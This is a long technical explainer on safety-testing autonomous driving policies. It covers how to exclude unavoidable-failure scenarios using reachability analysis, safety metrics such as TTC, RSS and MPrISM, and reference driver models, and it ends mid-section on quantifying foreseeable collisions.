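# Testing policies on hard but solvable scenarios drawn from outside a violation set

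## What a violation set is and why tests are drawn from outside it

Safety testing of an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a robot controller or a trained software agent, means running it through many situations, mostly in simulation, and recording where it fails. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary use, so engineers build them on purpose, but they can easily build a crash that nobody could have prevented. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) ran three crash-finding programs against the standard autopilot of the driving simulator CARLA at 60 mph. Only 24 to 40 percent of the collisions, depending on the program, passed their rough check for whether the crash was avoidable. One remedy is to first identify the situations where failure is unavoidable, then draw the tests from the rest.

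Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) rounds a bend and comes upon a stopped vehicle. The *policy* is the rule, hand-written or learned, that chooses actions based on what it observes. Here it sets how hard the car brakes. A *scenario* is a starting state together with the behaviour of everything the policy does not control. In this example, it consists of the car's speed, the gap, and the other vehicle remaining stationary. A *safety metric* is a number computed from a state or a scenario, with a threshold that separates safe from unsafe. The obvious metric here is the smallest gap between the vehicles, and the violation is a collision. The *violation set* contains all scenarios in which the metric crosses its threshold. Its *complement* contains all the other scenarios under consideration.

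The same scenario can lie in one policy's violation set and outside another's. Suppose a car can brake but not steer, and it reacts instantly. Stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a). From 20 m/s, a policy that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m, and one that brakes at 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m. If an obstacle is 50 m ahead, only the second policy crashes. A violation set therefore means little unless we state which policy it holds for, or that it holds for every possible policy.

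The formal definition belongs to scenario optimisation, a branch of mathematics concerned with decisions based on sampled cases. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024), in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, state it for a decision θ and a scenario ω. Every scenario has a constraint set Θ(ω), which contains the decisions that are acceptable if that scenario comes about. The violation set of the decision is

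V(θ) = { ω : θ ∉ Θ(ω) },

that is, the scenarios whose constraint the decision breaks. The probability of drawing a scenario from this set is the decision's violation probability. Nothing in the definition is special to safety: *A Scenario-Based Approach for Stochastic Economic Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies it to energy costs under uncertain electricity prices and calls the same probability the risk. For the car, θ is a policy and Θ(ω) is the collection of policies that stop in time. A scenario is hopeless when Θ(ω) is empty, or, put differently, when it lies in the violation set of every policy at once.

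### Already failed, bound to fail, and failed by this policy

Three different sets could be called "the violation set", and the test changes greatly depending on which one the tester excludes. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) has a compact notation for all three, which is adapted slightly here. Let h(s) be positive when the state s breaks the safety constraint. For the car, h is minus the gap. One of the three sets contains the states already in violation, those with h(s) > 0.

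Now let a policy π run from s, and take the worst value of h anywhere along the way:

W(π, s) = max over t of h(s(t)).

If W(π, s) > 0, this policy fails sooner or later, and all such states together form the policy's own failure set. Finally, take the best result that any policy can achieve:

W*(s) = min over π of W(π, s).

If W*(s) > 0, every policy fails. These states form the *unavoidable set*, and whatever lies outside it is *solvable*.

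With a gap of 50 m, h is −50, so the car is not yet in violation. Full braking would stop it with 10 m to spare, so W* is −10 and the scenario is solvable. The gentle policy needs 30 m more than it has, so its W is +30 and it fails. With a gap of 30 m, h is still negative at −30, but W* is +10 and the car will crash whatever it does. The braking limit of 5 m/s² comes from an emergency-braking example in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021). Under that limit, the solvable states are those whose gap is at least v²/10.

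The sets are nested, because every state already in violation is unavoidable and every unavoidable state belongs to every policy's failure set. If a tester leaves out only the states already in violation, the 30 m case stays in the pool and counts against any policy tested on it. Leaving out the tested policy's own failure set is worse, because no failures remain to find and the pass rate is 100 percent by construction, however good or bad the policy is. If the tester leaves out the unavoidable set, the remaining failures are exactly those that a better policy would have avoided.

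So the set has to come from a source other than the tested policy's record. That source can be physics, a claim about all possible policies, or a reference policy, such as a driver model, whose success is evidence that a case can be solved. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related objection to test generators that stay within states the tested driving system can recover from. It argues that a state may still be physically solvable when that system cannot recover from it, and that such states are the ones worth testing.

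"Whatever the policy does" leaves open what the rest of the world is free to do. In a fixed scenario, the other vehicles' behaviour is set in advance, and the scenario is solvable if some course of action avoids failure given that behaviour. Many authors use a stricter definition. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, call a state safe only if some policy avoids failure under all possible outcomes of its actions. A car 10 m behind a lorry with better brakes may be unsafe in this sense because the lorry could brake hard, even though the car can avoid a crash if the lorry keeps its speed. The stricter definition excludes some scenarios that are solvable when the other vehicles' behaviour is fixed, but the scenarios it keeps are clearly solvable.

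Hindsight creates the opposite problem. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van. The recording shows that the car could have avoided the child by swerving half a second earlier, but the child wasn't visible then, so no policy had a reason to swerve. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) deals with this by counting a collision as avoidable only if both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other party in at least 90 percent of the 60 frames before impact. It excludes runs with unavoidable collisions from its analysis. The rule gives the car a reasonable time to react at the test speed of 3 m/s, but at motorway speeds it would count collisions as avoidable too readily.

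The literature has no single name for these ideas, and "complement of a violation set" is a description rather than an established method. Robotics researchers noticed the unavoidable set early in work on motion planning and called it "obstacle shadows" or "regions of inevitable collision". *Inevitable collision states* later formally defined an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle no matter what trajectory it follows. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies the definition to aircraft, which cannot stop and wait. There, a state is lost if every path the aircraft can fly from it eventually passes through forbidden space. Researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) speak of feasible regions, control theorists of controlled invariant sets or viable initial sets, and people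 who test cars of avoidable collisions.

People who test automated vehicles have not always distinguished avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) lists avoidability among the supplementary properties of a test case, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) sorts methods by whether they analyse it. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reviewed several rival techniques and found none that classified its scenarios by whether the accident was avoidable.

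### Easy, hard but solvable, and unsolvable

Once the unavoidable set is in place, scenarios fall into three grades. For the car at 20 m/s they look like this:

| Gap at first sight | Braking needed to stop | Result at 5 m/s² (the limit) | Result at 2.5 m/s² (gentle policy) | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.0 m/s² | stops 60 m short | stops 20 m short | easy |
| 50 m | 4.0 m/s² | stops 10 m short | hits at 12.2 m/s | hard but solvable |
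| 30 m | 6.7 m/s² | hits at 10 m/s | hits at 15.8 m/s | unsolvable |

A crash in the easy case points to a gross defect, perhaps a failure to detect the stopped vehicle. A pass there is little evidence of skill, since almost any policy passes. In the 50 m case, braking differently would have prevented a crash, and a pass separates the firm policy from the gentle one. In the 30 m case, a crash can happen even with perfect driving. Counting it lowers the scores of good and bad policies alike, and training on it can make a policy worse. Ma and colleagues warn that an agent loses performance if its training keeps trying to satisfy the constraint from states where that is impossible.

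Unsolvable cases are still useful if the tester measures the severity of the outcome. Both policies crash at 30 m, but one hits at 10 m/s and the other at nearly 16. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train controllers to perform the task where safety is possible and to minimize peak harm where it is not. They pushed a humanoid robot that stood near a set of boxes representing a person. After a light push, it kept its balance and stayed clear of the boxes. After a strong one, it let itself fall away from them and protected its head and hands. A test of how well a controller limits harm has to draw scenarios from inside the unavoidable set.

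The line between easy and hard scenarios is a convention, but whether a scenario is solvable is a matter of fact once the vehicle's capabilities are assumed. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018) gives its model car two braking limits, one for passenger comfort and one for what the hardware can do. Divided by the car's mass, these limits are about 2.9 and 7.9 m/s², which give stopping distances of roughly 68 and 25 m from 20 m/s. Under the comfort limit, the 50 m case in the table becomes unsolvable, and under the physical limit, the 30 m case becomes solvable. A claim that a scenario was fair should always include the assumed braking limit.

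Solvability also has to be judged at the start of the scenario rather than just before the crash, because any run that starts in a solvable state and ends in a collision enters the unavoidable set somewhere on the way. With a gap of 50 m, the gentle policy enters it after 20 m, when the car is travelling at 17.3 m/s and has exactly the 30 m it needs to stop under full braking. This happens about one second into the run, two seconds before impact. Jain and colleagues define a *bug* as a state from which the policy is unsafe although a safe policy exists, and a *fault* as the particular decision that can take the system from a safe state to an unsafe one. If a car accelerates towards a wall, its state when it turned a corner 27 steps earlier is also a bug, though nothing was wrong with the turn. A follow-up, *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic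 Problems* (2026), keeps these definitions and looks for faster ways to decide whether a safe policy exists.

The check in *Teach-to-Crash* shows the problem with judging too late whether a collision was avoidable. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had either 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road to stop at 6.5 m/s² with 1.5 m to spare. When Ghazal and colleagues lowered the autopilot's target speed by 20 percent, the avoidable share of their own program's collisions rose from 40 to 80 percent. Some of the "unavoidable" crashes at the higher speed were probably unavoidable only because the car had arrived too fast, and the policy controls the car's speed. Ghazal and colleagues treat the label as weak evidence.

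### Fair tests and hard tests

Leaving out the unavoidable set makes a test fair, but not hard. Most solvable scenarios are easy, with a long empty road and a distant obstacle, so the policy will mostly succeed if a tester draws from them at random. Testers can make the test hard by sampling from the *boundary band*, the solvable scenarios close to the unavoidable set. The term comes from *ScenePilot*, where it also implies that the tested system fails in those scenarios.

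Chou and colleagues looked for starting conditions from which safety is "hard but not necessarily impossible", because they had observed that a slow car can trivially defeat a plain requirement not to crash by cutting in front of a fast one. For a car following another, they computed a set of states from which some controller can stay safe whatever the car ahead does within given limits. A standard random-search tool, run 100 times against the cruise control of Comma AI, an open-source driving package, found violations in 68 runs. Only 51 of those runs started inside the computed set. The other 17, a quarter of the failures, started from states where the researchers could not show that any controller would have stayed safe. For six simpler controllers, that share was between 4 and 6 percent, so the unfairness of an unfiltered search varies a good deal with the system under test.

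To assess difficulty, they compared solvable starts well inside the solvable set with solvable starts on its edge. When the lead car was not deliberately made difficult to follow, Comma AI's cruise control broke the safety specification in 15 percent of runs from the interior and 44 percent of runs from the edge. None of these violations was a crash; the car mostly followed too closely.

Starting close to the edge does not always have this effect. When the lead car braked as hard as it could, one of the simpler controllers crashed in 40 percent of runs that started in the interior but only 29 percent of those that started on the edge. Chou and colleagues explain that with more room at the start, the controller speeds up towards its target and is going fast by the time it closes on the slow car ahead. Starting on the edge catches failures that happen in the first moments of a run. Failures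 that build up slowly depend more on what the lead car does afterwards, so a tester who wants hard cases has to choose that behaviour as carefully as the starting gap.

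## Computing the set from physics

Braking distance determines whether a car can stop for a stationary obstacle. If other road users are moving, the tester also has to assume what they will do, and most safety metrics add an assumption about how the tested car responds. The same scenario can violate one metric and satisfy another, so the tester must choose the metric first. The running example is still the car at 20 m/s that brakes at up to 5 m/s² and needs 40 m to stop.

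### Time to collision

*Time to collision* (TTC) is the time left until impact if both vehicles keep their current speed and heading. For a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f,

TTC = gap / (v_r − v_f),

and TTC is infinite when the rear car is not the faster one. The metric is popular in industry and research, and it needs only a distance and two speeds. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, cite traffic studies that set the alarm at 1.5 s.

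A fixed threshold like this does not match the boundary of the unavoidable set. When the car is behind a stopped vehicle, the threshold excludes gaps shorter than 1.5·v metres, but the car needs v²/10 metres to stop. Both distances are 22.5 m at 15 m/s. At 10 m/s the car can stop within 10 m, so the threshold excludes solvable cases with gaps between 10 and 15 m. At 20 m/s it admits unsolvable cases with gaps between 30 and 40 m. Raising the threshold would admit fewer unsolvable cases at high speed but exclude more solvable ones at low speed.

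TTC also doesn't account for danger that depends on a change of speed. Two cars driving 2 m apart at 20 m/s have an infinite TTC, but they crash if the front car brakes fully and the rear car reacts 0.3 s late. The formula covers only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so it leaves out a car cutting in from the next lane until that car has moved over.

### The RSS safe distance

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted to turn the legal duty of care into formulas that engineers can verify. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot avoid a neighbour that drives into it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes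 by others.

For one car following another, RSS requires a gap larger than

d = max{ 0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + a_max·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max) }.

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a_max is its maximum acceleration during that time, b_min is the minimum braking it must then apply, and b_max is the maximum braking the front car may apply. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, pessimistically assuming that it speeds up until then. The third term is its braking distance from that higher speed. The last is the front car's braking distance, which the rear car can count on as extra room.

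*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) uses a response time of 0.3 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a braking rate of 5 m/s². With those values and both cars travelling at 20 m/s, the formula gives 6.0 + 0.1 + 42.4 − 40.0 = 8.5 m. If the front vehicle is stationary, the last term is zero and the distance is 48.5 m.

The result depends heavily on the constants. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* gives about 2 s as a common-sense response time for human drivers and suggests that automated vehicles could respond much faster. Increasing the response time from 0.3 s to 2 s increases the safe distance from 8.5 m to 61.6 m. If the response time stays at 0.3 s but the front car can brake at 8 m/s² while the rear car brakes at 5 m/s², the distance is 23.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values to be settled with regulators, and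 Intel calls its own values suggestions. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, add road geometry, vehicle condition and the environment to the calculation. They conclude that allowing for the worst case of each may restrict a car far more, and that safety cannot be guaranteed in some situations. The hardest situations are those where conditions change during braking.

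If the constants are right, a scenario with a gap larger than d is solvable however the front car brakes within its limit. A scenario with a smaller gap may still be solvable. Behind a stopped vehicle, RSS rules out gaps up to 48.5 m, although a car that reacts instantly can stop in 40 m. A real delay of 0.3 s accounts for 6 m of the difference. The other 2.5 m come from the assumption that the car accelerates during the delay, which a sensible policy would not do.

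RSS can also sort crashes by blame. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, trained a search program to make a simulated pedestrian collide with a car at a crossing. In most of the crashes it found, the car was not at fault; in one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. The researchers then rewarded the program only for crashes in which the car had broken RSS rules. Every crash now included some improper driving, and in most, the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the time. In one of the new crashes, sensor noise kept the car from stopping at all.

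However, blame is different from solvability. In another of their runs, the car braked hard, responded properly at every step and still hit the pedestrian. Under RSS, the car is not to blame, but the rules do not establish whether a different manoeuvre would have avoided the collision.

### Searching for an escape

The *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric* (MPrISM) replaces the fixed response with a search. Weng, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, developed it with the US road-safety agency NHTSA. It starts from a snapshot of traffic and treats each other road user in turn as an attacker. For every time step n, it computes

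min over the attacker's actions of ( max over the car's actions of the distance between them after n steps ).

If that distance is no more than a collision radius, the attacker can force a crash at step n. The metric is the earliest such time over all road users. Weng and colleagues used ten steps of 0.1 s and a radius of 2 m, and limited each vehicle's acceleration and steering to what its tyres and engine allow.

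The analysis assumes that at most one road user is hostile and the rest cooperate, because otherwise a boxed-in car would be in danger almost all the time. Under this assumption, 571 of 2,079 snapshots of a car surrounded by four others were unsafe. The snapshots varied the car's position, speed and heading. When the car drove straight ahead at the same speed as its neighbours, no position was unsafe.

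When used to define a test set, MPrISM assumes worst-case behaviour from other road users but searches only one second ahead. It rates a snapshot unsafe if a hostile neighbour could force a crash, though most neighbours will not try. It also misses unavoidable crashes that are more than a second away. A car at 20 m/s needs four seconds to stop under full braking and covers 17.5 m in the first of them. If a stopped vehicle is 30 m ahead, the crash is already unavoidable, but MPrISM still rates the situation safe. The order of the min and the max also slightly favours the car, because it chooses its escape knowing the attacker's whole plan.

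### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The general tool for computing the unavoidable set is *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) starts with a distance function l(x), which is positive while the state x is clear of failure and zero or negative once failure has occurred. For the car, l is the gap, which is h from the previous section with the sign reversed.

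Now choose a course of action u and follow the system from x up to a final time T. The smallest value of l along the way is the worst moment of that run. The *value function* is the best worst moment that any course of action can achieve:

V(x) = max over u of ( min over t of l(state at time t) ).

Apart from the time limit, V is the earlier W* with its sign reversed, so it is 10 at a gap of 50 m and −10 at 30 m. The *backward reachable tube* is the set of states where V(x) ≤ 0. The system fails before time T from any of these states, whatever controls it applies, so the tube is the unavoidable set for that time horizon.

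Trying every course of action is impossible, so the computation works backwards from the final time, when V simply equals l. One time step earlier, the value of a state is either its own distance or the best value the controls can reach next, whichever is smaller:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(next state, t + Δt) }.

As the time step shrinks to zero, this rule becomes a partial differential equation, which standard software can solve. For the car at 20 m/s, the first step of 0.1 s adds all gaps up to 1.975 m to the tube, since the car travels that far even under full braking. The boundary is at 17.5 m after 1 s and 30 m after 2 s, and it stops growing at 40 m after 4 s. A horizon shorter than the full manoeuvre therefore leaves some unsolvable cases outside the tube.

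The computation treats other road users as a second player who chooses actions to minimize the value at each step, while the car chooses actions to maximize it. The tube then contains every state from which the other road users can force a collision, the stricter of the two definitions in the previous section. The value function also supplies a controller, which takes the action that raises V fastest. From any state outside the tube, the tester can run this controller and watch the car avoid a collision.

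The four approaches can be compared using the car approaching a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s. The car can avoid a crash from 45 m away but not from 30 m.

| Metric | Assumption about others | Assumption about the tested car | 30 m (unsolvable) | 45 m (solvable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, alarm at 1 s | keep speed and heading | keeps speed and heading | safe | safe |
| RSS, response time 0.3 s | front vehicle brakes fully | reacts late, then brakes | unsafe | unsafe |
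| MPrISM, 1 s ahead | one attacks, the rest cooperate | makes the best escape | safe | safe |
| Reachability, 4 s or more | fixed or hostile, as the tester chooses | makes the best escape | unsafe | safe |

Only reachability gets both cases right, but it takes by far the most computation. The usual method stores V on a grid over all possible states. In Lin and Bansal's simplest example, a car moving at constant speed must avoid a circle. Its state has three dimensions (two coordinates and a heading), so a grid with 101 values in each has about a million points. At the same resolution, five dimensions need about ten billion points, and the nine dimensions of three such cars need about 10^18. Lin and Bansal call grids practically intractable beyond about five dimensions, and a traffic scene with a few vehicles has well over five.

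A neural network can replace the grid. DeepReach, the method that Lin and Bansal build on, trains a network to satisfy the differential equation directly, so the computation needed depends on the complexity of the value function rather than the number of grid points. This gives up the grid's guarantee, because the network can be wrong anywhere. If its values are too high, it labels states as safe even when a crash is unavoidable. To correct this, Lin and Bansal sampled states that the network labeled safe, ran the network's own controller from them, and looked for crashes. They then replaced the threshold of zero with the highest value the network had given to any crashing state, and repeated the procedure until a statistical check on 75,683 fresh samples found no more crashes.

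In the three-car problem, the correction removed 26 percent of the states that the network had rated safe, but it removed almost none in the single-car version with a well-trained network. Learned boundaries seem to be least reliable in large problems, which are also too large to solve on a grid. Two generators of adversarial traffic avoid the full computation in other ways. FREA learns a feasible region from data, and ScenePilot scores scenarios against a braking limit.

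### How accurate the metrics are

Yan and colleagues compared metrics on 5,050 simulated drives with known outcomes. Each drive covered 400 m of a three-lane highway, and 50 of them ended in a crash. At each moment, they held the other vehicles to their recorded movements and used an optimiser to search for any escape over the next 2 s within the limits of the car's tyres. If none existed, the collision was unavoidable from then on. This method computes the unavoidable set for a fixed scenario from a recording.

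A good metric raises an alarm at or before that moment, and raises none on a drive without a crash. *Recall* is the share of moments needing an alarm that got one, and *precision* is the share of alarms that were justified. If a tester uses the metric to draw the boundary, low recall leaves unsolvable cases in the test set, while low precision excludes solvable ones.

MPrISM had the highest recall but generally the lowest precision. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM), from a German research project, assumes that the tested car makes its best manoeuvre while everyone else keeps going straight at a constant speed. It had higher recall than TTC at similar precision. Yan and colleagues report curves for a range of alarm thresholds rather than a single figure for each metric. They recommend MPrISM for an onboard safety guard, where missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and suggest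 that PCM may be better for judging a vehicle's performance on the road.

Two drives show how the metrics failed. In one, the car overtook another vehicle without incident, but MPrISM predicted that the other vehicle would swerve into it. In the other, a vehicle in the next lane cut in sharply and hit the car. PCM modelled that vehicle as driving straight on, so it found an escape that did not exist, and TTC left the vehicle out because it was still in the next lane.

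Vehicle shape also matters, because MPrISM represents each vehicle as a single circle. In the harmless overtaking manoeuvre, the circles overlapped although the vehicle bodies would not have touched. In a third drive, the bodies collided without the circles overlapping. Raising the collision radius from 2 to 4 m improved recall but lowered precision.

Yan and colleagues also tested the metrics on a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where one car entered without giving way. MPrISM warned of the crash 0.7 s before it became unavoidable, PCM warned of it 0.5 s before, and TTC missed it.

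Their measure also has limits. Two seconds is too short to catch every unavoidable crash at highway speed. The basic version of the optimiser does not require the car to stay on the road, so driving into a ditch counts as avoiding the crash. The sample is also small, at fifty crashes.

Haydon and colleagues checked an RSS condition against simulation in a harder setting, where a car turns right across oncoming traffic and the only response considered is braking as hard as possible. Their software derived a condition on the two cars' positions and speeds under which this response is provably safe. They then simulated 2,916 combinations of positions and speeds, each with eight different accelerations of the oncoming car, for 23,328 runs in all. They counted a combination as unsafe if any of its eight runs ended in a collision.

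| Result of the simulations | RSS condition met | RSS condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (a collision in at least one run) | 0 | 558 |
| Safe (no collision in any run) | 2,296 | 62 |

No unsafe combination passed the condition, as the proof requires, so recall is 100 percent. Of the 620 combinations that failed it, 558 were unsafe, a precision of 90 percent. The condition rejected 62 of the 2,358 safe combinations, or 2.6 percent. Some of those 62 may actually be unsafe, because the oncoming car kept a constant acceleration in each run and might have caused a crash by varying it.

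That is an excellent result for a safety rule, but the 558 are not all unsolvable. Haydon and colleagues point out that a combination failing the condition may still be safe with another response, such as accelerating out of the junction. The number of collisions in the eight runs also varied greatly between combinations. Where only one of the eight runs ended in a crash, braking was enough to avoid one in the other seven, so those seven scenarios are solvable. A tester who excluded all 620 combinations would lose many more fair tests than the table suggests.

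### Cautious and optimistic boundaries

A boundary that is too cautious excludes solvable scenarios. These tend to be the hardest ones, because raising the threshold first removes scenarios with a small positive V. If the tester in the running example demands a margin of 10 m, the test excludes all gaps between 40 and 50 m, which require nearly full braking. A boundary that is too optimistic includes scenarios that no policy can pass, and the tester then blames the policy for failing them.

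For testing, a boundary that is too cautious is probably worse than one that is too optimistic. An optimistic boundary lets in unsolvable scenarios, but a tester can remove them later by rechecking each recorded failure with a slower, more exact search for an escape. A cautious boundary excludes some solvable scenarios, which are never run and so leave no record to recheck. For a safety device on the road, the optimistic error is worse because it can kill someone, while the cautious one is mostly a nuisance. A boundary borrowed from a safety device is therefore likely to be too cautious for testing.

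Lin and Bansal's correction shows how the excess builds up. They deliberately undertrained a network on the single-car problem, and its errors were concentrated around one heading. The correction applies one threshold everywhere, so it shrank the safe set at all headings, including those where the network was nearly right. When they sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error and corrected each group separately, the safe set was 35 percent larger with the same guarantee. Checking with the network's own controller makes the result even more conservative, since a better controller might have escaped from some of the states where this one failed.

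Mootz, Amani and Akhavian quantified this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026). A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what happens next, and its compressed internal description of the scene is called the *latent*. A *latent safety filter* uses the latent to decide whether a planned action is safe. If it isn't, a backup policy takes over. They tested such filters in a simulation where a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze containing a block visible only to the camera. They counted an action as a hazard if it made the ball hit the block or a wall, either immediately or while the ball braked to a stop.

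They compared three designs. In the first, the filter reads the latent of an ordinary world model. In the second, the world model also learns from examples labelled safe or hazardous. In the third, a separate network learns from those labels alone and supplies its own latent. They set each filter's threshold with a target of accepting about 2 percent of the hazards, then counted the safe actions it refused.

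They also grouped similar latents and actions into cells and measured the *overlap*, the share of safe actions whose cell also contained a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share to accept no hazard in the data. The filters in the test could make finer distinctions, so they refused fewer safe actions.

| Latent that the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused (2% of hazards accepted) | Safe actions refused (0.2% accepted) | Hazards from the block accepted (at the 2% setting) | Goals reached |
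|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 67% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 28% | 3% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of its goals, but far more of its runs ended in a collision. Cutting the accepted hazards from 2 percent to 0.2 percent roughly doubled the refusals in the first two designs. Even the best design rejected more than a quarter of the safe actions at the stricter setting.

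The ordinary world model's filter rejects 30 percent of the safe actions and accepts 15 percent of the hazards caused by the block, because its latent doesn't contain the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block stands, so that the same action is safe in one and hazardous in the other. This filter couldn't distinguish the scenes in any pair, while the filter with the separate network got 86 percent of the pairs right. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the information is missing. A boundary for driving tests would have the same problem if it left out, say, the wetness of the road.

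These results come from one maze and one world model. "Safe" here means safe with braking as the backup, so the filters reject some actions that could have been safe with a better backup.

### When the set has flat sides

In most problems the boundary is an irregular surface that the tester can only probe point by point. But Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* that the set of safe car-following scenarios is *convex* if the following car's acceleration is a linear function of the two speeds and the gap, and if "safe" means that time to collision (TTC) stays above a fixed threshold η. Every point on the straight line between two safe scenarios is then safe too.

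The proof relies on the controller being linear, which makes the gap and both speeds at every time step linear in the starting state and the front car's accelerations, apart from a constant. The condition TTC > η means that the gap is larger than η·(v_r − v_f), which is a linear inequality. Each time step therefore cuts the space of scenarios along a plane, and the safe set is what remains after all the cuts. A tester could draw a straight line from any safe scenario and calculate exactly where it crosses the boundary.

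Both conditions matter. Suppose the boundary comes from braking distances, both cars brake equally hard, and the rear car is doing 20 m/s and reacts instantly. The rear car needs no gap if the front car is also doing 20 m/s, and 40 m if the front car is stopped. Halfway between these two safe scenarios, the front car is doing 10 m/s and the gap is 20 m. The rear car needs 30 m, so the midpoint is unsafe and the safe set is not convex.

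The convex set is also specific to the policy under test, a linear controller. The scenarios outside it are the ones where that controller fails, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that many of them are inherently unavoidable. A fair test would have to use the linear controller as a reference policy and test a different policy.

In practice, convexity made it little easier to calculate what share of all scenarios is dangerous, with a threshold of 1 s. For scenarios of five time steps (one second), the exact calculation took 36 minutes and gave 6.77 percent, while random sampling took 18 seconds and gave 6.73 percent. Two sampling methods designed for convex shapes were slower and less accurate than random sampling, perhaps because the set is oddly proportioned. For scenarios of five seconds, the exact method was no longer feasible, and random sampling gave an estimate of 17 percent.

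Zhou and colleagues then ranked models of the cruise controls in six production cars by this share. The model with the shortest desired following time, 0.47 s, ranked safest. Its controller reacts strongly to differences in speed, and a small difference in speed makes TTC long even when the gap is short. A metric based on following distance, such as RSS, could well have ranked the cars differently.

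## Using other drivers and policies to show that a case can be solved

Computing the unavoidable set is practical only for small problems. A tester who cannot compute it can run each scenario with a reference policy, such as a driver model or another trained agent, and keep the scenario if that policy avoids failure. One successful run is enough, because it shows that at least one course of action avoids failure.

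### The skilled and attentive driver

UN Regulation 157 applies this idea to the approval of cars. Since 2021 it has covered automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car within its lane. An amendment raised their maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). These systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision counts as preventable if a simulated human driver who is skilled and attentive would have avoided it.

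In the regulation's original driver model, the driver notices a vehicle cutting in once that vehicle has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 s to assess the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

Suppose this driver is travelling at 20 m/s and begins to assess a stopped vehicle as soon as it comes into view. The car covers 23 m before braking starts, 11.5 m while the braking builds up and 20.7 m at full braking, or about 55 m in all. A car that braked at 7.6 m/s² from the first instant would stop in 26 m. If the stopped vehicle comes into view between 26 and 55 m away, the scenario is solvable with those brakes, but a crash counts as unpreventable because this driver could not stop in time.

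The model also never steers. If the next lane is free, a car at 20 m/s that can accelerate sideways at 5 m/s² can move 2 m aside in 0.9 s, while covering 18 m of road. Swerving can therefore easily avoid some collisions that no driver could prevent by braking.

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved a broader regulation, which requires fully automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to enter into force about a month later. However, a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the agreement six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

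The new rules may not rely on a single driver model. In May 2026 the UK proposed explanatory text, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under this text, manufacturers would explain how they apply the "competent and careful" driver standard, and could use either a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach. Two manufacturers could then disagree about which cases are preventable.

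### A probability instead of a verdict

Regulation 157 does not define "reasonably foreseeable" numerically, and what it counts as "preventable" depends on the driver model. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) proposes a way to calculate both.

They treat foreseeability as a matter of frequency. Let x stand for the numbers that describe a scenario of a given type, such as the lead car's speed and how hard it brakes, and let n be the number of such scenarios in an hour of driving. They look for a range from x_L to x_U such that

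E[n] · (1 − P(x_L ≤ x ≤ x_U)) = ε.

The left side is the expected number of scenarios per hour that fall outside the range. The tester chooses ε, the rate below which events count as unforeseeable.

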